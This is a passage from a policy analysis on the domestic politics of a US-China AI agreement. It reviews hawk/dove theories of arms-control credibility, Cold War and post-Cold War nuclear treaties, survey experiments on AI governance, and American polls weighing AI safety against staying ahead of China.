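The first part is what remains for civilian use. The second is the country's share of what the two rivals are competing for, multiplied by *g*, which measures how much the politician cares about winning it. Hawks have a high *g*, and doves have a low one.

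To see the dove's problem, suppose both countries spend 25% and a treaty would cut both to 15%. The senator with the deciding vote has a *g* of 2, and the dovish president has a *g* of 0.4.

| | No treaty | Both countries cut | The rival cheats and stays at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator (*g* = 2) | 1.75 | 1.85 | 1.60 |
| Dovish president (*g* = 0.4) | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

The senator wants the treaty only if the rival will keep it. The president wants it either way, because the president would be glad to cut military spending even if the rival did not. The president knows from secret intelligence whether the rival will cheat, but the senator can't infer this from the president's signature. With these numbers, the senator needs to be at least 60% sure that the rival will comply, so a senator who thinks the chances are even will vote no. A president with the senator's *g* of 2 would never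 sign a treaty the rival meant to break, so the senator could take that president's signature as proof that the rival would comply.

A dovish president can overcome this problem by persuading a legislator who specialises in defence and has seen the same intelligence to endorse the treaty. This endorser may want the president to fail for partisan reasons. Suppose the endorser also has a *g* of 2 and would get an extra 0.2 from the treaty's defeat. To win the endorsement, the president has to offer something worth at least 0.10 if the rival will comply (1.75 + 0.2 − 1.85), and at least 0.35 if the rival will cheat. Other senators can see what the president offered, so they can infer from a small offer that the endorser thinks the treaty is safe. The endorsement can therefore be informative even when everybody knows that the president gave something in return for it.

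Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties with Moscow. In each pair, a Republican president signed one treaty and a Democrat signed the other. SALT I and SALT II limited long-range nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and SORT and New START reduced the number of deployed warheads after it ended.

| Treaty | President | What the president gave for support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | A new submarine and bomber, which the White House wanted anyway | Approved 88–2 in the Senate |
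| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | Growth in military spending of about 4%, instead of the 3% he had requested | Withdrawn before a vote |
| SORT, 2002 | Bush, Republican | Very little | Approved unanimously |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons | Approved 71–26 |

Jimmy Carter needed Sam Nunn's support to get the SALT II treaty through the Senate, because other senators trusted Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, on military matters. Nunn said he would support the treaty in return for a bigger defence budget, and he and two colleagues asked for annual growth of 4 to 5% after inflation. Carter resisted for months, then announced an increase of around 4% on December 12, 1979. About two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the administration gave up on the treaty. One historian of the episode thinks the treaty would have passed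 if the Senate had voted in August.

Barack Obama's first choice of endorser was Jon Kyl, a Republican senator with a long record of opposing arms control. The administration was in touch with Kyl at least 30 times and promised $80 billion for modernisation, then about $4 billion more after Republican gains in the 2010 midterms. Kyl withdrew his support anyway. Obama kept the funding offer open and secured endorsements from another Republican senator, Bob Corker, and from former officials in Republican administrations.

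New START and SORT are the more informative pair because their terms were so similar. By some counts SORT made the deeper cuts, and its provisions for checking compliance were so weak that John Kerry, then a senator, called it as flimsy a treaty as the Senate had ever considered. It still passed with no votes against. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy for Obama, said that Bush, unlike Obama, could have relied on legislators' trust. But between the two treaties, Russia invaded Georgia and American politics became more partisan. Comparing two pairs of treaties cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of Obama's reputation as a dove.

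Kreps and colleagues have a good reason for leaving voters out of their model. Just before the vote on New START, a Pew survey found that most Americans supported the treaty but that 83% had heard little or nothing about it. The opposition that cost Obama $85 billion came from senators. A president in this position could easily conclude that cooperation is unpopular with the public, even though the public has barely noticed it.

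### How the offer looks from the other side

A peace offer also has to convince the rival, and a hawk's reputation makes that harder. In April and May 2021, two experiments with more than 4,500 Americans reversed the roles in the Arctic scenario. A Russian leader closed some of Russia's bases, and respondents said whether the United States should close some of its own. When the United States was the stronger power in the region and Russia closed one base, about 30% wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was a hawk, and about 46% if he was a dove. Respondents were 31 percentage points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace.

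The researchers expected that a hawk could make up for this with a bigger gesture. Closing five of seven bases raised support for reciprocating, but the hawk still trailed by about 12 points. When Russia started stronger and closed only one base, hardly anyone wanted to reciprocate, and the leader's reputation made no real difference. So a reputation that reassures voters at home can make the other country's public suspicious, and people care about the balance of power at least as much as about who makes the offer.

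According to Joe Clare's *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* (2014), adversaries concede more to doves who face a hawkish opposition at home, because they want to keep those doves in office.

Goldfien's 2025 article in *International Security* considers the leaders of both rival states together. Hawks have more credibility with their own public, while doves want a deal more. Credibility matters most to a leader who has to face voters. In an autocracy the public can't remove the leader, and the senior officials who sometimes can are usually well informed about foreign affairs, so they don't need to rely on the leader's reputation to judge the international situation. Goldfien concludes that hawks are best placed to end rivalries in democracies and doves in autocracies. The article tests this on the end of the Cold War, with Ronald Reagan as the democratic hawk and Mikhail Gorbachev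 as the autocratic dove, and on the peace between Israel and Egypt in the late 1970s, with Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat in the same roles.

The cases fit the theory, but the hawk and dove labels are open to dispute. Cukierman and Tommasi used Sadat as an example of a hawk who made peace, because he had led a fairly effective military campaign against Israel. If scholars can put the same man in both categories, they can easily fit a famous case to either theory after the event. The survey experiments avoid this problem because the researchers assign the labels before respondents give their opinions.

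On Goldfien's theory, the ideal pair for a US-China agreement on AI would be an American hawk, whose reputation would help win support at home, and a Chinese leader whose eagerness for a deal would help in the negotiations.

### From troops and warheads to AI

The reasoning behind the hawk's advantage should apply to AI, because voters know even less about AI than about missiles and have more need of somebody else's judgement. But a "hawk" could be a politician who is tough on China or one who is reluctant to restrain AI, and the two don't always go together. In the Bayes example, voters learn more from a supporter who would be less willing to back a bad version of the deal. A senator who detests the Chinese government but has warned for years that AI could be catastrophic might back almost any limit on it, so voters would learn less from the senator's support than a general reputation for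 toughness suggests. The most persuasive supporter would be somebody who had opposed limits on AI and also distrusted China.

Trump comes close to that description, since he talks of beating China and is reluctant to add guardrails. If he accepted limits on AI development, voters would have some reason to think that something serious had changed his mind. But they also know that he likes making deals, and a president who seems to want a deal for its own sake loses most of the hawk's advantage. When Trump was preparing to meet the North Korean leader in 2018, Mattes and Weeks thought that his hawkish reputation would probably help him at home, while Kreps, Saunders and Schultz were sceptical.

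Richards, the president in the Arctic experiments, also had an easier task than Trump would. He had a reputation for toughness but had never promised to keep American troops in the Arctic. A president who has promised to win the AI race would have the hawk's advantage but would also risk an audience cost for going back on his word. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger, because none of them included a hawk who broke a specific promise.

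Success would be harder to see as well. The hawk gained approval only after people learned that Chinese troops had left the Arctic, which a satellite can photograph. If an AI agreement works, an accident doesn't happen or a dangerous model doesn't get built, and voters may never hear about it, whereas a failure would be in the news. A hawkish president who makes an AI agreement might therefore risk the penalty for failure with little chance of the reward for success.

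The size of the commitment matters too. Cukierman and Tommasi's reasoning implies that hawks have the advantage on large and unusual policy changes. A halt in training large models would be such a change. A dove could probably agree to talks and an incident channel without much trouble, since these are neither large nor unusual.

Some disagreements over AI are about values rather than facts. A hawk's support for cooperation is persuasive because it suggests that the hawk knows something in favor of it. That would do little to persuade a voter who believes on principle that governments shouldn't restrict technology, or one who would accept a serious risk of accidents to keep America ahead. A hawk's support is likely to be most persuasive on factual questions, such as whether inspectors could detect cheating.

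The ratification premium applies only partly to AI cooperation, because talks and incident channels don't need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Kreps and colleagues expect partisan conflict to push Democratic presidents in particular towards agreements that avoid a vote. A president would still want hawks in Congress to stay quiet, and tighter chip controls would be an obvious concession to them. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, but the timing alone doesn't show that the administration was trying to placate hawks.

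Offers of this kind could do more damage to an AI agreement than they did to nuclear treaties. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected when Carter and Obama promised more military spending to get their treaties through, and a new submarine did not undo a limit on missiles. Computing power is harder to divide between military and civilian uses. If a president won over hawks by exempting military laboratories from a limit on training large models, those laboratories could train the models the agreement was supposed to prevent, and China would have little reason to comply.

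## Experiments on AI agreements and the AI race

The experiments described so far were about troops, territory and missiles. Nearly all experiments on AI policy measure support for a policy instead of approval of the leader who adopts it, so they can't measure an approval penalty. They can still show which terms people want in an AI agreement and how easily an argument about China changes their minds.

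### An early test of arms-race arguments

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reported an experiment with 2,000 American adults, carried out years before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people. All participants read that leading analysts said the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. About a quarter read nothing else, and the rest also read one of three short articles.

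The nationalist article argued that the United States should spend much more on AI to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. The arms-race article warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not understand or control. It ended with Elon Musk's prediction that competition over AI would be the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity article repeated the warning about military AI word for word, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be a historic disaster, but that people could use it for good if they managed it properly.

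Participants then rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

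| Article | Agreed with more military investment | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% |
| Arms-race | 46% | 50% |
| Common-humanity | 50% | 51% |

A gap of up to six points between any two rows could be due to chance, so none of the articles clearly changed the share of people who agreed with either statement. But Zhang and Dafoe found one effect on how strongly people felt. Among those who read the arms-race article, 18% strongly agreed with more military investment and 20% disagreed, compared with 23% and 14% of those who read no article.

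Zhang and Dafoe describe this effect as a 27% decrease in agreement. This is probably the relative fall in the average score after some statistical adjustment. It can't be 27 percentage points, because the share who agreed fell by only three. The answers listed in *Appendix B* of their survey give an average score of 0.62 for people who read no article and 0.43 for people who read the arms-race article, a relative fall of 31%. Describing the drop as a percentage makes it sound larger than it was, because zero is the midpoint of the scale. The score fell by 0.19 on a scale four points wide, and the same drop from a starting score of 1.5 would have been only 13%.

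The effect could also be a fluke. Zhang and Dafoe tested three articles on two statements each, and six independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time even if no article had any effect. The common-humanity article had no effect, which is odd because it differed from the arms-race article only in its closing quotation. Perhaps a prediction of world war worries people in a way that Hawking's more hopeful warning does not. Even if the effect is real, the arms-race article made people less keen to race but not clearly keener to cooperate.

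Support for building up military AI was almost unrelated to support for cooperating with China. The correlation was −0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship. It was still only −0.12 among people who had read the arms-race article, according to *Appendix C*. Many Americans evidently saw no contradiction between the two policies. A president could offer voters both, much as Carter and Obama offered senators military spending alongside their treaties.

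The nationalist article may have failed because it told people little that they didn't already believe. In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked half the participants to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. About 46% put American research above average or best in the world, and 53% said the same of Chinese research. Everybody in the experiment, including the people given no article, had also just read that an arms race was under way.

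### Which AI rules people choose

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment on AI regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen innovation or people's safety, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

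Aiming for safety instead of innovation made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. People preferred governments to technology firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about three points each. Participants also rated each proposal separately on a seven-point scale. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint, so people were not just choosing the better of two things they disliked. About two in five participants failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them barely changed the results.

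For an American president, the results on safety are more encouraging than those on international rules. Americans had among the strongest preferences for safety, but no clear preference between national and international rules. Chinese participants preferred national rules. Across all seven countries, international rules were most popular for AI in war, where one country's decisions most obviously endanger others.

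The preference for international rules also changed with the order of the questions. It was about three points stronger for the topic people considered last than for the one they considered first, a difference roughly as large as the average preference. Voters' opinions on this point may therefore depend on what else they have just been thinking about.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable cared more about safety, and that being on the left or the right made no difference to which rules people preferred. But *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found to its authors' surprise that people who perceived more risk from AI were more supportive of its military use.

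The proposals in the seven-country experiment did not specify which states would take part. An American who picked the international option may have imagined an agreement with Britain and Japan, and may feel differently about one with China. Respondents could also choose safety without having to accept that a rival might get ahead.

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, came closer to testing who takes part. They surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, China, India, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom between June and August 2024. Participants chose between international agreements that varied in these features:

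- **Participation:** 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries
- **Who writes the proposal:** the United States, China, the European Union, the United Nations, or India and Brazil together
- **Enforcement:** none, domestic, multilateral or global
- **Subject:** user data, jobs, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or AI risks in general

In the early results, people most strongly preferred broad participation. People in all six countries preferred the United Nations to lead, and support for some kind of enforcement was strong.

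This is a problem for an agreement between the United States and China, since two countries are far fewer than the smallest number tested. Gallego and colleagues had expected people to see broad agreements as more effective and to worry that the United States and China would act in their own interests. If that is why people preferred broad agreements, a president might gain support by inviting other countries to join or by giving the United Nations a role in inspections. But an agreement between the two leading AI powers could limit more AI development than a 40-country agreement without them. Participants could not take this into account because the experiment specified how many countries joined but not which ones.

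Participants named weapons and job losses most often as concerns, but proposals to protect user data were more popular. Gallego and colleagues suggest that people may expect rules on data to work better. If so, frightening voters about AI won't win their support for an agreement unless they also believe it would work.

In a third study, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults who should be in charge of advanced AI. They ran the survey in March and April 2025 for RAND, an American research institute. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at six or higher, and 48% rated it at ten. American leadership in AI was rated at six or higher by 72%, and the same share did so for their concern about China leading.

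Participants also said whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems. "None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of those who chose a specific kind of organisation preferred either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. People who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose each kind of organisation, including a multinational partnership, over "none of the above".

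Each extra point of concern about China was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above", and about 11% higher odds of choosing private firms. Sargent and colleagues conclude that the two countries may need to ease their rivalry before Americans accept oversight by non-American institutions. The evidence for this is weak, because concern about China was not clearly related to choosing a multinational partnership. This part of the study also compares people who already held different views, so it can't show whether becoming more worried about China would change a person's choice.

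"Multinational" doesn't specify whether China would be a member, and its membership could matter a great deal. In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li ran parallel surveys in the two countries and found that each public trusted the rival's government less than any other actor to govern AI.

### Whether support survives the arguments against

People may support a treaty in a survey only because they haven't thought of the objections, so the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation shows participants the objections first. For *Artificial Intelligence* (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, 2024), the program gave 3,610 registered voters a briefing on each proposal and had them judge arguments for and against it before giving their opinion. Experts on both sides had reviewed the text to make sure it was balanced and the arguments were the strongest available.

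One proposal was a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can decide to fire on a target without a human. Weapons could still use AI to find targets. A United Nations agency would inspect members' weapons, and countries that stayed out would come under pressure to adopt the ban. After considering the arguments, 81% of respondents wanted the United States to work towards such a treaty, including 77% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats.

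Another proposal covered more of civilian AI. Countries would agree on rules for large AI projects, including that humans could always shut the systems down, and an international agency would inspect the projects. Seventy-seven percent of voters supported this, including 71% of Republicans. Of the proposals in these surveys, it comes closest to a binding limit on AI development, although it would regulate large systems without stopping anyone from building them.

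Support for the weapons treaty fell seven points the following year, to 74%, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which was based on a survey of 1,202 adults. Some of the fall may be due to a change in who took part, because the 2024 survey covered only registered voters. Support in 2025 was 75% among Republicans and 77% among Democrats, both above the overall figure, so it must have been lower among people outside the two parties, who make up a larger share of all adults than of registered voters. But support among Democrats also fell by eight points, which a larger share of independents would not explain.

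In the 2025 survey, between 60% and 64% of Americans found each argument against the treaty convincing, including the main hawkish objection, that enemies could gain the upper hand if the United States and its allies restrained themselves. Between 74% and 81% found each argument in favour convincing. Since at least 60% found the hawkish objection convincing and 74% supported the treaty, at least 34% must have done both, and the true share could be much higher.

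Everyone in these surveys read arguments from both sides, so there was no comparison group to show how much any argument changed people's minds. The proposals also left out the hardest part of an agreement with China, because they described "member nations" without saying whether China would be one. People who imagined China signing the treaty and accepting inspections might be less willing to support a treaty that China ignored. Participants also didn't hear from politicians they trusted, who might attack the treaty in a real debate.

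### Bringing up the threat from China

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, tested a single argument against limits on AI, the threat of China becoming the world leader in the technology. It asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limited or allowed rapid AI development in the United States, then asked again after they had considered that threat.

| | Before considering China | After considering China |
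|---|---|---|
| Prefer limits on AI development | 66% | 50% |
| Prefer fast development | 19% | 33% |

Support for fast development rose by 14 points, and the lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17. The argument may not explain the whole change. The project doesn't describe a comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, and some people may have changed their answer because being asked again suggested that their first answer was wrong. But participants considered the threat only once, while a political campaign could repeat it for months.

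Bringing up China changed many answers in the America's New Majority Project survey, while Zhang and Dafoe's nationalist article changed almost none. This may be because the two tests started differently. Zhang and Dafoe told everybody about the arms race at the beginning, and both of their statements mentioned China. America's New Majority Project first asked about rapid development in the United States, so many people may not have thought about China until the survey raised it. If so, the argument will have the most effect on voters who have been thinking about AI as a domestic issue. It should have less effect in a debate about an agreement with China, where people are already thinking about China.

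The question was also about limits the United States would adopt alone, which could let China take the lead. That is a good reason to reconsider them. An AI agreement would limit China too, so an opponent would have to argue that China would cheat. Voters would easily believe this. In the same survey, 74% of Americans, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI development. Without credible inspections, many voters would probably see an agreement as a limit on America alone.

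Even after considering China, more people favored limits on AI than favored speed. In Change Research's poll *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters likewise chose stricter rules over staying ahead of China.

Two small online experiments tested ways to increase support for international cooperation on AI, and neither had a significant effect. In the first, 39 Americans considered whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI, and most concluded that they would trust nobody. In the second, 40 Americans imagined being president after a Chinese breakthrough in AI and decided whether to order a pre-emptive strike.

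We can learn almost nothing from these results about whether such exercises work. With about 20 people in each group, a gap of up to 30 percentage points on a yes-or-no question could be due to chance. Support also had little room to rise, because average agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI was already above 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. That statement is so easy to agree with that a high score is weak evidence of support for an actual agreement.

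The one suggestive result of the second experiment was that conservatives and liberals gave similar answers about cooperation, even though 90% of conservatives ordered the strike and only 20% of liberals did. The gap on the strike is too large to be chance. Groups this small could easily give similar answers about cooperation by chance, but the similarity fits Zhang and Dafoe's finding that people can favour both military strength and cooperation.

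Longer exposure to arguments about AI risk may change people's views more than reading a paragraph in a survey. The median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI rose from 50% to 70% among the audience at a public talk and discussion at Harvard, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But people who attend such a talk are unusual, as their starting estimate of 50% suggests, and the study didn't measure support for an agreement.

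### The missing experiment on approval

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether a leader cooperates with China on AI and then measured approval of the leader. This is a serious gap because support for a policy poorly predicts approval of the leader who adopts it.

The Arctic experiments on hawks and doves resemble the AI case in one respect, because they measured approval of a president who made a concession to China. Climate policy experiments are a closer match on international commitments. Conjoint and vignette experiments by Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) suggest that American candidates who play down their country's climate pledges may lose votes, so voters there seem to punish politicians for moving away from cooperation. But AI agreements have no target as familiar as the climate targets, which had been in the news for years. Casler and colleagues also argue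 that the climate targets' clear numbers make it easy for voters to see which politicians are ignoring them.

An experiment to fill the gap could reuse most elements of earlier ones. Participants would read about a fictional future president who has received a proposal for an AI agreement with China, and the researchers would randomly vary the following details.

| Detail | Versions | What the comparison would measure |
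|---|---|---|
| The president's decision | Signs, refuses, or holds out for better terms | The penalty for signing, compared with each alternative |
| The agreement | An incident channel, or a limit on training large models | Whether the penalty grows with the size of the sacrifice |
| Earlier promises | None, or a promise to beat China | The extra penalty for going back on a promise |
| The president's record | Hawk or dove | Whether the hawk's advantage extends to AI |
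| China's behaviour | Complies or cheats | The penalty for failure |

Participants should rate the president before and after learning how China behaved, as in Mattes and Weeks's experiment. Before learning the outcome, they should also say whether they expect China to comply. If people who expect cheating account for most of the initial penalty, the problem is distrust of China, which better inspections might reduce. If people who expect compliance disapprove just as much, inspections won't help.

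Asking respondents for their opinion of the agreement as well as of the president would be worthwhile, because it could show how many people dislike the agreement without thinking less of the president. The existing AI studies cannot show this. Asking the approval question first would keep the question about the agreement from influencing the approval answer.

Researchers would need to word the agreement carefully. "The president agreed to pause American AI development" and "the president got China to pause its AI development" could both describe the same agreement, but they might produce very different penalties. Researchers could show some participants a neutral description, and show others the same description followed by an attack from the opposition, a defence from the president, or both. The first group's answers would show how people react to the agreement itself, and comparing them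 with the other groups' answers would show how much a political fight raises or lowers the penalty.

To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-point penalty for signing, such an experiment would need about 3,100 people, half told about a president who signs and half about one who refuses. Researchers would need about 12,500 people to have the same chance of detecting that a broken promise makes the penalty five points bigger, because they would be comparing two penalties, each with its own margin of error. Adding a third decision, such as holding out for better terms, would require even more people.

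Even then, the experiment would probably exaggerate the effect on votes, because participants would know little about the president apart from the agreement. Researchers could check this with a second experiment, in which people choose between two candidates with randomly assigned positions on issues such as taxes, abortion, immigration and an AI agreement with China. If the agreement changed a candidate's chance of being picked by two percentage points and a tax proposal changed it by ten, a president could lose approval for signing but lose few votes at the next election.

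## American polls on AI agreements and on staying ahead of China

Most Americans say it is important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and most also support rules that could slow American AI down. Supporters and opponents of an AI agreement can therefore both cite polls in their favor. These results conflict less than they seem to, because pollsters usually ask about one goal at a time, so people can endorse both safety and leadership. Few questions require a choice between the two, and their wording differs greatly.

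### How many Americans want to lead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 43% think it is extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% think it is somewhat important, and 22% think it is not too important or not important at all. Republicans (54%) were more likely than Democrats (34%) to say it is extremely or very important, counting people who lean towards each party. The age gap was wider, with 56% of people aged 65 and over saying so, compared with 26% of those under 30.

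RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a more competitive public. Based on a 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, it answers "a resounding yes" to the question of whether Americans share the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win.

The two surveys' results are closer than they look, because RAND's 72% includes everyone who rated American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, while Pew's 43% includes only the two strongest answers. Adding Pew's "somewhat important" gives 77%. Neither question mentions anything the country would have to give up to lead, so neither can show that winning the race should be "a top national priority", as RAND also concluded. RAND's respondents felt more strongly about safety, since 48% gave the top score to monitoring the most capable systems and 37% gave it to American leadership.

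Support was lower in a poll that let people reject the idea of a race. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, had YouGov ask 1,000 registered voters in May how important it was to win the AI race. A quarter chose the answer that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress. Half said winning was very or somewhat important, 10% said it was not important and 15% weren't sure. (The report's summary gives 54% for very or somewhat important, but the figures in its chart add up to 50%.) Among Democrats, 35% said AI was not a race and 21% said winning was very important. The extra answer may not explain the whole gap between this poll and Pew's, because "winning the AI race" also sounds more combative than being the world's leader.

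Many of the people who want America to lead don't think it is leading now. In a Pew survey, 12% said the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, 36% said China was more advanced, 18% said the two were about equal and 33% weren't sure. But when people rated each country's AI research separately in YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May survey of 1,068 adult citizens, 48% called American research better than average or the best in the world, and 48% said the same of Chinese research. More people gave the top rating to the United States (12%) than to China (6%).

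Politicians who oppose limits on AI usually warn that the United States would lose its lead. That warning may not make much sense to people who think China is already ahead. They might welcome an agreement because it would restrain China, or oppose it because it would stop America from catching up. The polls don't show which reaction is more common.

### How many want rules and a slower pace

Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said this of AI in the United States, while 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans.

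The AP-NORC poll also asked the same people to rate several goals for government policy on AI, which allows a fairer comparison than using separate polls. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. The figure for China is close to Pew's 43%, so two polls with different questions agree fairly well on how many people feel strongly about the competition. Many more feel strongly about human control, but these figures imply that at least about a quarter of adults rated both human control and competing with China extremely or very important.

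Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 86% of adults wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Given four options for the pace at which American companies should develop AI, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

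Some of the worry voters expressed in September may fade, because it followed warnings about rogue AI agents and calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies. But voters were already worried in June, when AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that 56% of likely voters were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI and 18% were more excited than concerned.

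Other polls have led to headlines about safety beating competition without asking respondents to choose between them. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors, writers and others whose work AI threatens. Guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. This doesn't show that people would give up the lead to get guardrails, since they may want both but support one more strongly.

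Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults that the polling firm ran in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Sixty percent called competing with other countries a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, but five of the other six reasons listed were more popular, led by curing diseases at 83%. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. Regulating AI the way governments regulate software was at least as popular, so more than a quarter of respondents must have supported both, even though the two proposals are hard to combine.

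### What happens when people have to choose

In Change Research's April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favoured the rules than opposed them. Most of the 2,299 voters in the firm's March 2025 survey also supported rules that would make American companies less competitive. Most voters in that survey also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow down China's AI development. Change Research concluded that voters care about both safety and the lead, and that most choose safety when the two conflict.

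*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of people in the September 2026 Politico Poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Even so, respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

Some people who accept a risk of extinction for the sake of a lead in technology probably think the risk is real but tiny. Others may reason that China will build the dangerous AI even if America slows down, so Americans would face the same risk from a weaker position. Anyone who believes this has good reason to reject a slowdown by America alone and to support one that binds both countries.

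The wording also helps explain why these polls differ. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development but not China, and 86% supported the standards. Change Research described the policy as stricter rules and mentioned losing the lead to China, and a smaller majority supported it. The Politico Poll described the policy as slowing down, and opinion was split. Support seems to fall as pollsters say more about what America could lose. Wording may not be the only cause, because the three pollsters used different samples in different months. But America's New Majority Project saw a similar fall after raising the threat from China.

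Wording can also help the cautious side. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" to AI and moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach. But the question defined that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so even a committed China hawk could choose it. The poll is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the AI talks with China and most of the recent growth in AI's abilities.

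The institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters shows how much support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered. Respondents preferred a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe, to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the same ban by 66% to 21%. Support for an identically worded ban on local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI rules to data centres with safeguards.

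A poll could make an AI agreement with China look popular by comparing it with an unlimited arms race, or unpopular by comparing it with strict American rules that don't depend on China keeping its promises. A president's opponents will make the second comparison if they can. Neither comparison is dishonest, since either alternative could happen if the president didn't sign.

The table sets out the main questions, with the wording shortened.

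| Question | Poll and date | Sample | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Pew | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not |
| How important is it for the US to be the world leader in AI development and use, from 0 to 10? | RAND, March–April 2025 | 2,000 adults | RAND | 72% gave 6 or more |
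| How important is winning the AI race, or is AI not a race? | American Compass, May 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | American Compass, which wants a ban on AI chip sales to China | 50% very or somewhat important, 25% not a race |
| Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | AP-NORC, reported by Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Associated Press and NORC | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
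| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows AI down? | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults | Quinnipiac University | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Stricter AI rules, even if the US may lose its lead to China? | Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Change Research | Majority for stricter rules |
| Is it acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk from AI? | Politico Poll, quoted by Goddard, September 2026 | Americans | Politico | Split |
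| Mandatory standards for advanced AI, or no regulation? | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for oversight of AI | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI | Just under two-thirds support |
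| Should US companies share AI research with Chinese companies? | YouGov, May 2026 | 1,068 adult citizens | YouGov | 10% should, 53% should not, 36% not sure |
| Should the US sell AI chips to China? | American Compass, May 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | American Compass | 58% none, 33% only less advanced chips, 9% the most advanced |

### Slowing alone and slowing together

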